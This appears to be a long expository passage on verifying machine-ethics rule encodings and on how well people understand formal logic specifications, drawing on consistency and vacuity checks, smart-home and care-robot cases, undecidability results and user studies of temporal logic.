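To test for consistency, a designer enters all the rules and facts and uses a tool to look for a situation in which they all hold. If a prover derives a contradiction instead, either the rules conflict or the logic can't express them properly, as with the data protection rules. In standard deontic logic, those rules lead to a contradiction only when the designer adds the fact that the company processed the data unlawfully. A careful designer therefore repeats the test with a breach of each rule in turn.

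In a countermodel search, the designer picks a claim and uses a tool to look for a situation in which all the rules hold but the claim fails. The claim can be one that should follow from the rules, such as "neither robot harms a patient", or one that should not, such as "the company must kill Mary". In the hospital example, a countermodel shows that code O leaves one robot free to switch off the life support. If the tool finds nothing, the designer learns only that there is no countermodel up to the size it tried.

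The most direct check is to fix the facts and work out what the rules then permit or require, as Menger did by hand for Mally's principles. It works best when the designer derives every consequence of a given kind, including the ones that seem obvious. Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, describe an agent called C with two moral rules, not to hurt anyone and not to lie, where the first takes priority. C turns down a meeting date and has to give A and B a reason. There are four possible reasons: C has a date with A's wife, C is ill, A is bad at organising meetings, or C has had an accident in a car that B lent. The first and third would hurt A, and the last would hurt B. Mermet and Simon work out what C may tell A. The same steps give the column for B:

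| True reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | illness or the car | date with A's wife |
| Illness | illness | illness |
| A organises badly | illness or the car | A organises badly |
| Accident in B's car | the car | any of the other three |

C must therefore tell B about the date with A's wife. If C has damaged B's car, C is also allowed to hide the damage from B by inventing such a date. The rules depend only on whether an answer hurts the person who hears it, and they don't account for A and B talking to each other. Someone who worked out only the column for A would miss these consequences.

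To check a scenario property, the designer describes a situation, states the right action and has a model checker try every combination of the remaining facts. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that their smart home evacuates in every fire, day or night, whatever the other background facts. The double effect reasoner fails this test, and the counterexample is a fire at night.

To test for vacuous truth, the designer takes a property that has already passed, replaces part of it with something harder to satisfy, and runs the check again. If "whenever p happens, q follows" still passes when q is replaced by a statement that is always false, then p never happens and the original result gives no information about q. Bremner and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by adding the property that their governor eventually selects a task.

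The table lists some of the gaps from the cases, with a check that finds each one and a check that it passes.

| Gap | Found by | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every act becomes obligatory after a data breach | consistency test that includes the breach | consistency test without the breach |
| The house stays put in a fire at night | fire scenario with all background facts | proof that the program applies its five conditions |
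| The third-law formula swaps human and robot | test for vacuous truth | ordinary model checking |
| The Kantian law prohibits every well-formed maxim | search for a model with a permissible joke | consistency test of the law alone |
| The aircraft may choose power lines over an empty road | scenario property naming both sites, with the plans in either order | proof that it picks a most ethical plan |
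| C tells B about A's wife | deriving all of C's answers | proof that C follows its priorities |

### Right implementation and right rules

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties in their work into two classes. Properties in the first class state that the program carries out its ethical theory correctly, which often means it always chooses the least unethical option by the theory's standards. The proofs about the Asimov governor belong to the first class. Properties in the second class state that the rules give the right answer in set scenarios, such as a fire in the smart home or an emergency landing. The two classes roughly match the engineers' distinction between verification and validation.

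The smart home needs the second class. Its reasoner applied condition 4 as its designers had defined it, so a proof of correct implementation would have succeeded even though the residents stayed inside. The first class is more useful for trolley problems, because people disagree about the right answer and nobody can write an uncontroversial scenario property. A designer can still prove that a program follows the theory its owners chose. Dennis and Fisher call their examples first steps and ask other researchers to work out more systematically which properties such a program should have.

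Tests for consistency and vacuous truth fit neither class, because they don't require anyone to specify the right action. A designer can run them before anyone has agreed on a scenario. They reveal faults in how the rules fit together, but they miss a bad rule that is consistent and not vacuous, such as the one that kept the house from evacuating at night.

### How often specifications hold vacuously

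Engineers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously when a team first verifies a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings.

In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi (2002) checked 588 formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 that passed, 100 (21%) passed vacuously, meaning that some basic statement in the formula played no part in the result. Their program finds these cases by replacing each basic statement with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checking whether the formula still passes. An older method, which replaces only one part of each formula, worked on 411 of the 588 and found 34 vacuous passes.

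One of Purandare and Somenzi's examples is a circuit that multiplies numbers. The formula required the output to be valid if both inputs were valid at the start of a calculation. Of 24 replacements, 20 still passed. They examined those 20 and found that the model never set one of the circuit's inputs and that an overflow could corrupt part of the result. They also found that the output was always valid, whatever the inputs, so the formula could have been stronger.

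Some vacuous passes are harmless. In another of their examples, the test only showed a shorter way to write the same rule. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) therefore focused on a narrower fault, in which the condition that should trigger a requirement never arises. In their experience this always indicates a problem, and testing for it adds almost nothing to the running time.

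These rates come from circuits and may not carry over to machine ethics. But many ethical rules are conditionals about rare events such as fires and breaches, so many of their conditions might never arise. The narrower test would catch the printed third-law formula and the printed rescue-robot formula, whose condition requires a person to be in danger at every moment.

A vacuity check would not catch the theorem about H2, which is true even though H2 often falls into the hole. The theorem's condition is that the robot has a safe route whenever H2 is in danger. This holds in some runs, including those where H2 never approaches the hole, so the theorem is not vacuous. Besides checking whether the condition ever holds, a designer would have to check how often it fails and in which runs.

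A specification can contain a vacuous definition regardless of what system is checked against it. *Automated Kantian Ethics* printed a definition that makes every well-formed maxim "not universalizable". *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops tests for this kind of fault and concludes that these tests need not be harder than other simple checks on a specification.

### When the properties share the designer's blind spot

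The main objection to this checking is that somebody has to write the properties. A designer who forgets that people need light to leave a house may also leave it out of the properties. The 2021 smart home team required the house to attempt an evacuation, and an attempt in the dark satisfies that requirement.

Authors also tend to test a rule with the kind of case that made them write it. Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination a strict rule in their demonstration program, so a discriminatory action loses to any action that violates no strict rule. Their example is an action that discriminates to avoid a minor inconvenience, which the program rightly rejects. But protection of life is only an ordinary rule, despite having the highest priority number. If the only way to save a patient used a criterion that the program classed as discriminatory, the program would rank letting the patient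 die above saving them. This is not a programming error, because Drechsler and Plump state that strict rules override all others. A paramedic writing test scenarios would probably have included this case.

One reply is to get the scenarios from other people. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) did this in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* for a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. Its rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In the first version, the risk depended on the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state.

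Dyoub and Lisi converted the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that a program can use to trace which rules trigger which others. They looked for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules and found none. Every combination of severity and mental state had a rule. They then compared the model with a reference model drawn up with experts, which also included the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The robot's model lacked this factor, so the robot would have accepted a refusal whenever the immediate risk was low, even if the long-term consequences were serious. The structural tests could not have found this gap, because the rules were complete for the two factors they used.

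The reference model also had a problem, since the corrected robot failed to produce one of the two results that the model specified. For a moderately ill patient in a good mental state, with moderate long-term consequences, the degree of support for trying again later should have exceeded 0.7. Each rule multiplies the truth of its weakest condition by a certainty factor. The first rule yields a low risk with degree 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which Dyoub and Lisi report as the final result. By their own method, the rule that recommends a later attempt should multiply this by 0.8 again, which gives 0.512.

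Even if every input were completely true, applying these two rules in sequence would give a certainty of at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The certainty factors come from the reference model, so its rules can't produce the result it specifies for this patient. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the robot's model still contains errors. The fault may equally be in the expected value, so independent scenarios, though helpful, also need checking.

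The properties to check can also come from institutions. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) covers research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. It takes obligations and prohibitions from an ethics review, a data protection assessment, published research and the EU's AI Act, and turns them into constraints that a program can check. Reviewers may think of problems that programmers don't, but they can only review what the programmers tell them about the system.

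Another check, exhaustive enumeration, can find gaps that arise from combinations of facts. If fire and daylight are both variables, the checker combines them automatically, so nobody has to think of a fire at night as a special case. However, it combines only the facts in the model. Designers also exclude some cases by assumption, as Bremner and colleagues did with tied tasks, and the checker can miss gaps in those cases.

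The last reply concerns values that change after the system is in use. Dennis and Fisher imagine a program that learns its users' priorities, stores them as explicit rules, checks them again against standard scenarios and warns people if the new priorities conflict with ordinary ethics. This would catch a preference that stops the house from evacuating, but not one that causes trouble only outside those scenarios. For example, if a resident came to value being able to see in the evening, the double effect reasoner would refuse to switch on the lights, and testing it on scenarios about fires would not reveal the problem.

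Drechsler and Plump's program partly remedies this by reporting when two actions violate the same rules instead of choosing between them arbitrarily. They suggest using these reports to write new rules. In simulation, a report would alert someone to the aircraft's tie between the road and the power lines, but during an actual emergency there would be no time to consult anyone.

Companies that train language models face the same difficulty with their prose specifications of how a model should behave. In 2025, researchers tested such documents by generating many scenarios in which two principles conflict and looking for those where models responded very differently from one another. This method requires no formal logic, so it works for principles too vague to formalize, and it doesn't depend on one author to think of every scenario. But disagreement between models only suggests that the document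 may be contradictory or unclear, and models with similar training may agree on the same mistake. A prover can rule out contradictions in all cases at once, but only for rules exact enough to write as formulas.

### What no program can decide

A more radical objection is that complete checking is impossible. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a situation in which one of two actions is clearly right, all the information is available and nothing happens by chance, yet no program can always identify the right action.

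A suspected saboteur delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must detain her if any input signal could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. Otherwise, the robot must eventually release her. She promises that the software always finishes in time proportional to the length of the signal.

The argument depends on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

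For any program B and input y, the saboteur can write switch software that responds to a signal of n bits by running B on y for n steps, and misdirects the train only if B stops within those steps. The software always finishes quickly, as promised. But some signal will misdirect a train if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that always judged the saboteur correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

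The proof is sound, but it assumes that signals can be any length. If no signal could be longer than 20 bits, there would be about two million signals, and the robot could run the software on all of them. The theorem doesn't apply to finite models for the same reason, since a model checker can eventually examine every state. In practice the limit is time, as with the check of the Asimov governor, which had not finished after a week.

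The theorem also concerns a robot that must judge any program anyone might write. Designers usually need to check only one program, which they can keep simple to make checking easier. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They worry that governments and other users of autonomous weapons could cite the theorem to excuse misconduct as unavoidable, and they would prefer that nobody develop such weapons.

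With logics that can describe any number of individuals, a check may never finish. Mermet and Simon point out that first-order logic, which can express "everyone" and "someone", is only semi-decidable. If a claim follows from the rules, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't follow, the search may never end. That is a good reason to run a countermodel finder alongside a prover, although both may search forever when a false claim has only infinite countermodels.

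Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. This avoids the problem because checking a finished proof always ends, even though the search for one may not. The railway robot could then demand a proof and check it, but an honest engineer who could not find one would have to stay in custody.

### Systems that learn

Some researchers now apply these logics to systems that contain no ethical rules. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) wrote requirements for fairness and explainability and used a theorem prover to test two systems that make predictions from data: COMPAS, which estimates whether an offender will reoffend, and a system that predicted whether applicants would get a loan. Both violated some of the fairness and non-discrimination requirements and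 met others.

This kind of check tests a system against a rule that people supply, so it can miss a fault if the rule is badly chosen. One such rule is that a system with access to people's gender should not explicitly base its decisions on it. A system that relied on something closely linked to gender, such as a first name, could meet that rule and still discriminate.

Their logic adds time to standard deontic logic and assumes that at least one ideal world always exists, so it inherits the problem seen with the data protection rules. Suppose decisions must be fair, fair decisions must stand, and unfair decisions must be reversed. Once the system makes an unfair decision, the natural translation of these rules can produce the same contradiction.

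*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) builds a simplified model of an autonomous system, classifies the system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and model checks the result. Dennis and Fisher think that formal verification of purely learned ethics may be beyond current methods, but that the properties to be verified are still useful because people can test a system against them informally.

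### Cheap proofs and the statements they prove

Machine-checked proofs used to be slow and expensive to produce because a proof assistant needs every step, including the ones mathematicians leave out as obvious. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, people expected formalizing the theorem to take years. Anthropic's AI agents finished it in 11 days in September 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* puts the proof at 13 million lines. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that a team of 1,000 agents later did it again in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long.

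In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta reports that Axiom Math's agents have also translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code. Mehta adds that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, which is much closer to ethical rules than number theory is.

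The smart home's model has fewer than a dozen variables, so the cost of proofs should no longer prevent anyone from checking an encoding of that size, but someone still has to choose what to prove. For the second Fermat proof, Anthropic gave the agents the definitions and 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. For the first, Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a program confirmed that the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of formal mathematics. That comparison was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on how to write the theorem formally, whereas there is no agreed formal version of "the house keeps its residents safe".

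Proof checkers occasionally have bugs as well. Mereja reports that a bug in the proof assistant Lean briefly let through a false disproof of a famous conjecture in summer 2026. In ethical encodings, a wrong definition is more likely than a checker bug. Isabelle accepted Singh's proof that lying is prohibited, although the printed definitions would let the same steps prohibit carrying an umbrella. More computing power would not have exposed this problem, because the proof was valid. Vacuous properties are also among the easiest to prove, so a quick success can be a warning sign.

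Proofs that take little effort can help with validation if designers use them to look for problems. They could ask agents to prove that a joke is permissible and also that it is prohibited. If both proofs succeed, something is wrong with the definitions. Designers could also ask agents to derive what happens after each rule is broken.

Language models might also help to write the formulas. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a model could translate policy documents into candidate properties. Other tools would check these for problems such as contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve the result. The data protection rules suggest how much these tools could catch. The duties to keep and erase data had four possible translations, depending on where the obligation operator was placed. A consistency test that includes the breach rejects one. A redundancy test rejects two more,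 because in both of them the duty to process data lawfully already implies the duty to erase. The remaining translation gives the intended answer for Peter's data.

But if the model swaps the two duties, so that the company must erase lawfully processed data and keep the rest, it is just as consistent and no more redundant, so it passes the same tests. The printed formulas for the Asimov governor contain mistakes of this kind. The experts who approve a translated policy must catch such mistakes, and they can do so only if they can read the formulas.

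## Explaining the rules to people untrained in logic

People who can read a formula may still fail to foresee what it permits, and anyone who approves an ethical encoding needs to do both. Dennis and Fisher describe an argument that once stakeholders have approved the values and their ranking, the system is "correct by construction" and needs no further verification. Anyone who accepts this argument overlooks the difference between reading a formula and foreseeing what it permits.

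The argument has some force, because a resident can read a line that assigns −1 to having the lights on and object to it. Dennis and colleagues also think that clear encodings make it harder for someone to deploy a deliberately unethical system.

Dennis and Fisher reject the conclusion because of their smart home example. They argue that many people might have missed its fault even if somebody had first explained the mechanisms in plain English. This is a conjecture, since they did not show the encoding to any residents, but it is plausible because they had missed the problem themselves. They also consider the reply that designers should find out more carefully what people want, and answer that this is not always possible. Asking more carefully probably wouldn't have helped here, because the residents would have said that they wanted to save electricity and to get out of a fire, and the encoding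 already included both wishes.

Whether the rules are approved also depends on who is consulted. Dennis and colleagues ask whom designers consult and, more importantly, whom they leave out. For example, an overnight guest in the smart home would depend on rules that only the owner had approved.

### Goals that users could not specify

Users of Juno struggled even to list the goals of each action. Its designers mention this as a practical observation and give no experiment or numbers.

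In the smart home, it is difficult to list the goals each action achieves because they depend on the situation. If the residents want to be able to see, turning on the lights achieves this in the evening but not at noon, when they can see anyway. A user who writes one fixed list of goals for each action will be wrong in one of these situations.

Juno's remedy avoids this mistake by counting a system goal as a goal of an action only if the action causes it. Juno applies the but-for test separately in each situation, so turning on the lights has a goal in the evening but not at noon.

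This spares users a task they found hard, but the result still depends on causal chains they may not have thought through. Suppose firefighters are already leading everyone out. The house's evacuation attempt then makes no difference to anyone's safety, so by this rule it has no goal. A double effect reasoner that used these goals would forbid the attempt, because condition 3 requires an action to have a good goal. Someone who had approved "the goal is safety" would probably not expect the attempt to be forbidden.

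### Can people tell what a set of rules allows?

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this directly using signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a small grid, with rules for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

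In a simplified version of the task, blue must reach a flag within 30 steps and must never step next to a red guard. Suppose the rules are:

F[0,30] flag ∧ G[0,20] ¬next_to_guard

The two rules require blue to be at the flag at some point in steps 0 to 30 and to stay away from the guard throughout steps 0 to 20. Blue can obey both and still walk into the guard at step 25, so the rules don't guarantee a win. This fault is easy to miss because many plans that obey the rules do win.

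The 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. Each judged 30 cases, with three possible answers: the rules guarantee a win, they allow a loss, or no plan can satisfy them. On average, participants were right 45% of the time (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with about 33% for random guessing.

People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

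Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three, although they said they preferred the text. Longer and more deeply nested rules did not cause significantly more errors either, but even the longest had only 49 symbols.

Participants tended to err towards approval, which is a problem when people have to sign off on rules. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and then stopped. A resident would make the same mistake by signing the form after working out only that the house would evacuate in a fire at noon.

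Before the experiment, they reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such formulas. None had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

### A second attempt, with worked answers

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Each of their 55 participants judged ten sets of rules in a similar game. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to draw three plans that obeyed the rules and won before approving a set of rules, or one plan that obeyed the rules and lost before rejecting it. One of these groups also received automatic feedback on whether its plans obeyed the rules. A control group answered without drawing plans.

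| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work took about twice as long, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Familiarity with formal methods again made no significant difference.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans that people drew broke the rules. But when the rules were faulty, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed the rules. They had found winning plans, but three such plans can't rule out a losing plan that also obeys the rules.

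Both experiments used an abstract game and a single session. Residents know their own house far better than these participants knew the grid, which might help them. But residents would also have to decide what counts as a good outcome, whereas the game defined winning exactly.

### Common misreadings

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 90, 57 and 11 students in three rounds, and 29 researchers in another, on their understanding of linear temporal logic. The idea came from a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed it. In the two later student rounds, 23% and 24% of translations from formulas into English were wrong, as were 47% of translations from English into formulas. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong, respectively.

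One common mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that doesn't contain one. In the formula R → XXXR, R means that a red light is on and X means "at the next step". The formula means only that if the light is on at the first moment, it will be on three steps later. Four researchers and four of the eleven students in the last round thought it applied to later moments as well. When writing formulas, people left out G, the "always" operator, where they needed it.

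Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later collected more than 3,000 further answers for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different questions, so the figures are best compared within a column.

| Task | Beginners, after reading a textbook | Beginners, after a lecture | Students on a specialist course | Researchers at a symposium |
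|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one run obeys a formula | 27% | 20% | 2–3% | 8% |
| Describe a formula in English | 48% | 39% | 16% | 20% |
| Write a formula | 66% | 63% | 21–25% | 34% |

In every group, people were best at judging a single run and worst at writing a formula. Part of the gap comes from the format, since anyone can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Still, the gap suggests that designers should show people concrete runs where possible.

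*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor built on research into how people misunderstand this logic. About 254 users answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common misconception, leaving out an "always" operator or imagining one that wasn't there, accounted for 29% of the errors. After a wrong answer, the tutor shows a run on which the user's formula and the correct one differ. The figures don't measure whether the tutor reduces these mistakes.

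### What makes the mechanisms hard to follow

Someone reading the smart home's mechanisms one by one will find each of them true. The trouble comes from condition 4, which doesn't name the lights or any other variable, so the reader has to trace the whole causal chain to notice that the condition applies to the lights.

The number of checks also grows quickly as background facts are added. The house has four options, five conditions and two background facts. Each fact can be true or false, which gives four combinations and 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 small checks. With ten background facts, there would be 20,480. A computer can do these almost instantly, but nobody works through them by hand before signing a form.

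People also have trouble with the material conditional, "if x then y". Greenman and colleagues' catalogue of errors includes treating it as "x and y" and applying its second half to the next moment instead of the present one. Siu and colleagues cite a test in which students on a formal specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly but only 79% of implications. None of these students were beginners, so a resident would probably do worse. A resident would also need to know that a conditional whose first half is never true guarantees nothing.

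Even the names of variables can mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal specification referred to real things. The name `lights_on` suggests an ordinary lamp, which seems harmless. If the variable had been called `bad_thing_1`, Dennis and Fisher might have noticed sooner that the house had to do something its rules counted as bad to save its residents.

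A principle's everyday wording often differs from its formula. Most people would accept "do not use harm as a means to a good end" while thinking of serious injuries, but the formula counts any consequence with a negative value as harm, however small. Someone who approves the wording has therefore not approved the formula, even if both have the same name.

### One verdict in plain words

Suppose a resident asks why the house did nothing during the fire. A fair short answer would be:

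> The house did not evacuate people because they would have needed the lights to get out. Having the lights on counts as bad because it uses electricity, and the house may not use something bad to achieve something good.

This is true and easy to understand, but it leaves out several things:

- The rule ignores amounts. It would have given the same verdict if safety had counted 1,000 instead of 10.
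- In a fire at noon, the house could have evacuated even with every light on.
- The verdict depends on where the designer put the −1. If it had belonged to the electricity instead of the lights, this rule would have allowed the evacuation.
- Doing nothing was only Juno's default, and the reasoner had not approved it.

A resident who knew only the short answer might conclude that the house values electricity above human life and try to fix this by raising the value of safety, which would change nothing. Asking people to predict another case or choose a repair that works is therefore a better test of an explanation than asking whether they feel they understand it. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of research on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when their reported understanding and trust had increased.

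### Counterexamples told as stories

A model checker's counterexample is a list of values and steps, but a designer can retell it as a story that people untrained in logic can object to. For the smart home, the story might be "It is two in the morning and the kitchen is on fire. The house leaves the lights off and makes no attempt to get anyone out." Dennis and colleagues expect counterexamples to help users who change a system's values, because each one describes a specific situation where the change causes a problem. They did not test this on users. The surveys of temporal logic offer some indirect support, since people were better at judging single runs than whole formulas.

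But a story covers only one situation, and somebody has to choose it. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating edge cases automatically. In signal temporal logic, a program can calculate how narrowly a run satisfies a rule. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, a run in which it passes at 1.01 metres barely complies. People could look at a varied set of such runs and say which they dislike.

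This would work better for distances and speeds than for the smart home, where a fire is either burning or not. But the simplified house has only four combinations of fire and daylight, so a designer could tell a story for each. A house with ten background facts would have 1,024 combinations, and someone would have to choose which stories to tell.

Siu and colleagues propose another way to counter people's tendency to approve: offer several specifications and ask which one is right. If the options were presented as stories, residents could compare a dark house that does nothing with a lit house that people are leaving. They would choose an outcome, and the designer would then have to find rules that produce it.

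A program might also find the rules itself. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) covers learning formulas from users who know what they want but cannot write it in temporal logic. Standard methods show the user a proposed formula and, if it is wrong, ask for a counterexample, which non-experts may lack the skill to construct, according to the paper. Asking them to judge concrete behaviour avoids that step, but the program can learn only about the behaviour it asks about.

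### Explanations that compare two plans

People often want to know why a system did one thing rather than another. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that answers such questions about a robot's plans. The user asks "Why A rather than B?" and picks an ethical principle. The program then searches for a plan that includes B and satisfies the principle. If no such plan exists, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes B, and reports which facts make that plan impermissible. The answer gives both these facts and the reasons for the original plan.

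To test such explanations, Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, leaving out those who had finished implausibly fast or slowly. Each participant read a robot's judgement about the trolley problem, with a reason based on one of three principles:

- Utilitarianism: pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one.
- Deontology: pulling the lever is permissible because the act is not inherently bad.
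- Do no harm: pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of the one person.

Half of the groups also read about the alternative, leaving the lever alone. Participants then predicted the robot's judgement in a new case, where the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a bridge. They rated how likely each possible judgement was, regardless of their own moral views.

People who had read the utilitarian reason were more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of the push, and less likely to expect it to approve of refraining. They had evidently applied the principle to a new case, which many studies of explanations do not require of participants. But mentioning the alternative made no significant difference to the predictions. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may compare the options without being prompted.

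Every participant in the experiment received an explanation, so the results show that different reasons lead to different expectations, but not how much an explanation helps compared with none. The deontological result also depends on the value the designer gave to pushing the man, which the explanation left out. Participants had read only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and had to assume that the robot would classify pushing a man as bad. In the program, an action is bad only if the designer gives it a negative value. If the designer had scored the push as 0 and assigned the harm to a later consequence, as in the trolley model that applied the smart home's repair, the deontological robot would have permitted the push and these participants would have predicted wrongly.

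Unlike the three principles, double effect has several interacting conditions, and Krarup and colleagues name it as a principle for which an explanation might also have to include the rule itself. Comparison might help more there. Suppose a resident asks why the house did nothing rather than evacuate with the lights on. A full answer would include the fact that evacuating with the lights on fails condition 4. If the five conditions also apply to doing nothing, the answer would add that doing nothing fails conditions 3 and 5. The resident would then learn that the house's behaviour was not permissible either, which isn't clear from the short explanation above.

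### Proofs, shared authorship and language models

A readable proof makes it easier to find the premise to dispute. The proof for the smart home has only a few steps: the lights being on is bad; without the lights, people would not have been safe; their safety is good; no bad thing may be a means to a good one; so the house may not evacuate with the lights on. A resident who reads this will probably object to the first step, and changing it would remove the obstacle. Bringsjord and colleagues asked for proofs in this style in 2006, but people who can read a proof may still not look for faults in it.

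In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2025), 155 undergraduates used a program that teaches logic. Students who repaired faulty worked examples or filled in missing rules scored significantly better on a later test than a comparison group. The test measured how well they solved logic problems, not whether they could spot a bad moral rule. Designers could still try a similar exercise with stakeholders, asking them to find a known fault in a practice encoding before they review the real one.

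Experts in the rules could also help write them. Researchers at the French institute Inria developed Catala, a programming language for legislation, so that a lawyer and a programmer can work through a legal text together and place the code for each provision beside its wording. Its developers found a bug in the official calculator for French family benefits, which is evidence that the method can expose errors, but it doesn't show how well a lawyer can predict what the finished program will do.

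Both teams that studied signal temporal logic suggest that lawyers, auditors and others who look for broken rules or loopholes could also be better than experts in formal methods at finding such faults, but neither team tested this. In the smart home example, a lawyer might have asked whether "harm" includes an electricity bill, which was decided without discussion when the −1 was assigned.

Language models can write better English than mechanical translation produces. The temporal logic tutor turns F(n → Gz) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which its developers admit is confusing. A clearer version would be "at some point, either n is false or z is true from then on". The text in Siu and colleagues' experiment also followed the structure of the formulas closely, so a model's explanation might help even though that text did not.

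But a fluent explanation can hide a difference that a clumsy one preserves. A model asked to explain condition 4 might write "the house must not use harm as a means", which is how people already understand the principle but again leaves out the lamp. Designers can guard against some of these errors by having a second model translate the explanation back into a formula without seeing the original, then comparing the two formulas. For linear temporal logic, a program can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent, as Prasad and colleagues note. This check would catch a missing "always", but it would not catch a bad rule that had been explained accurately.
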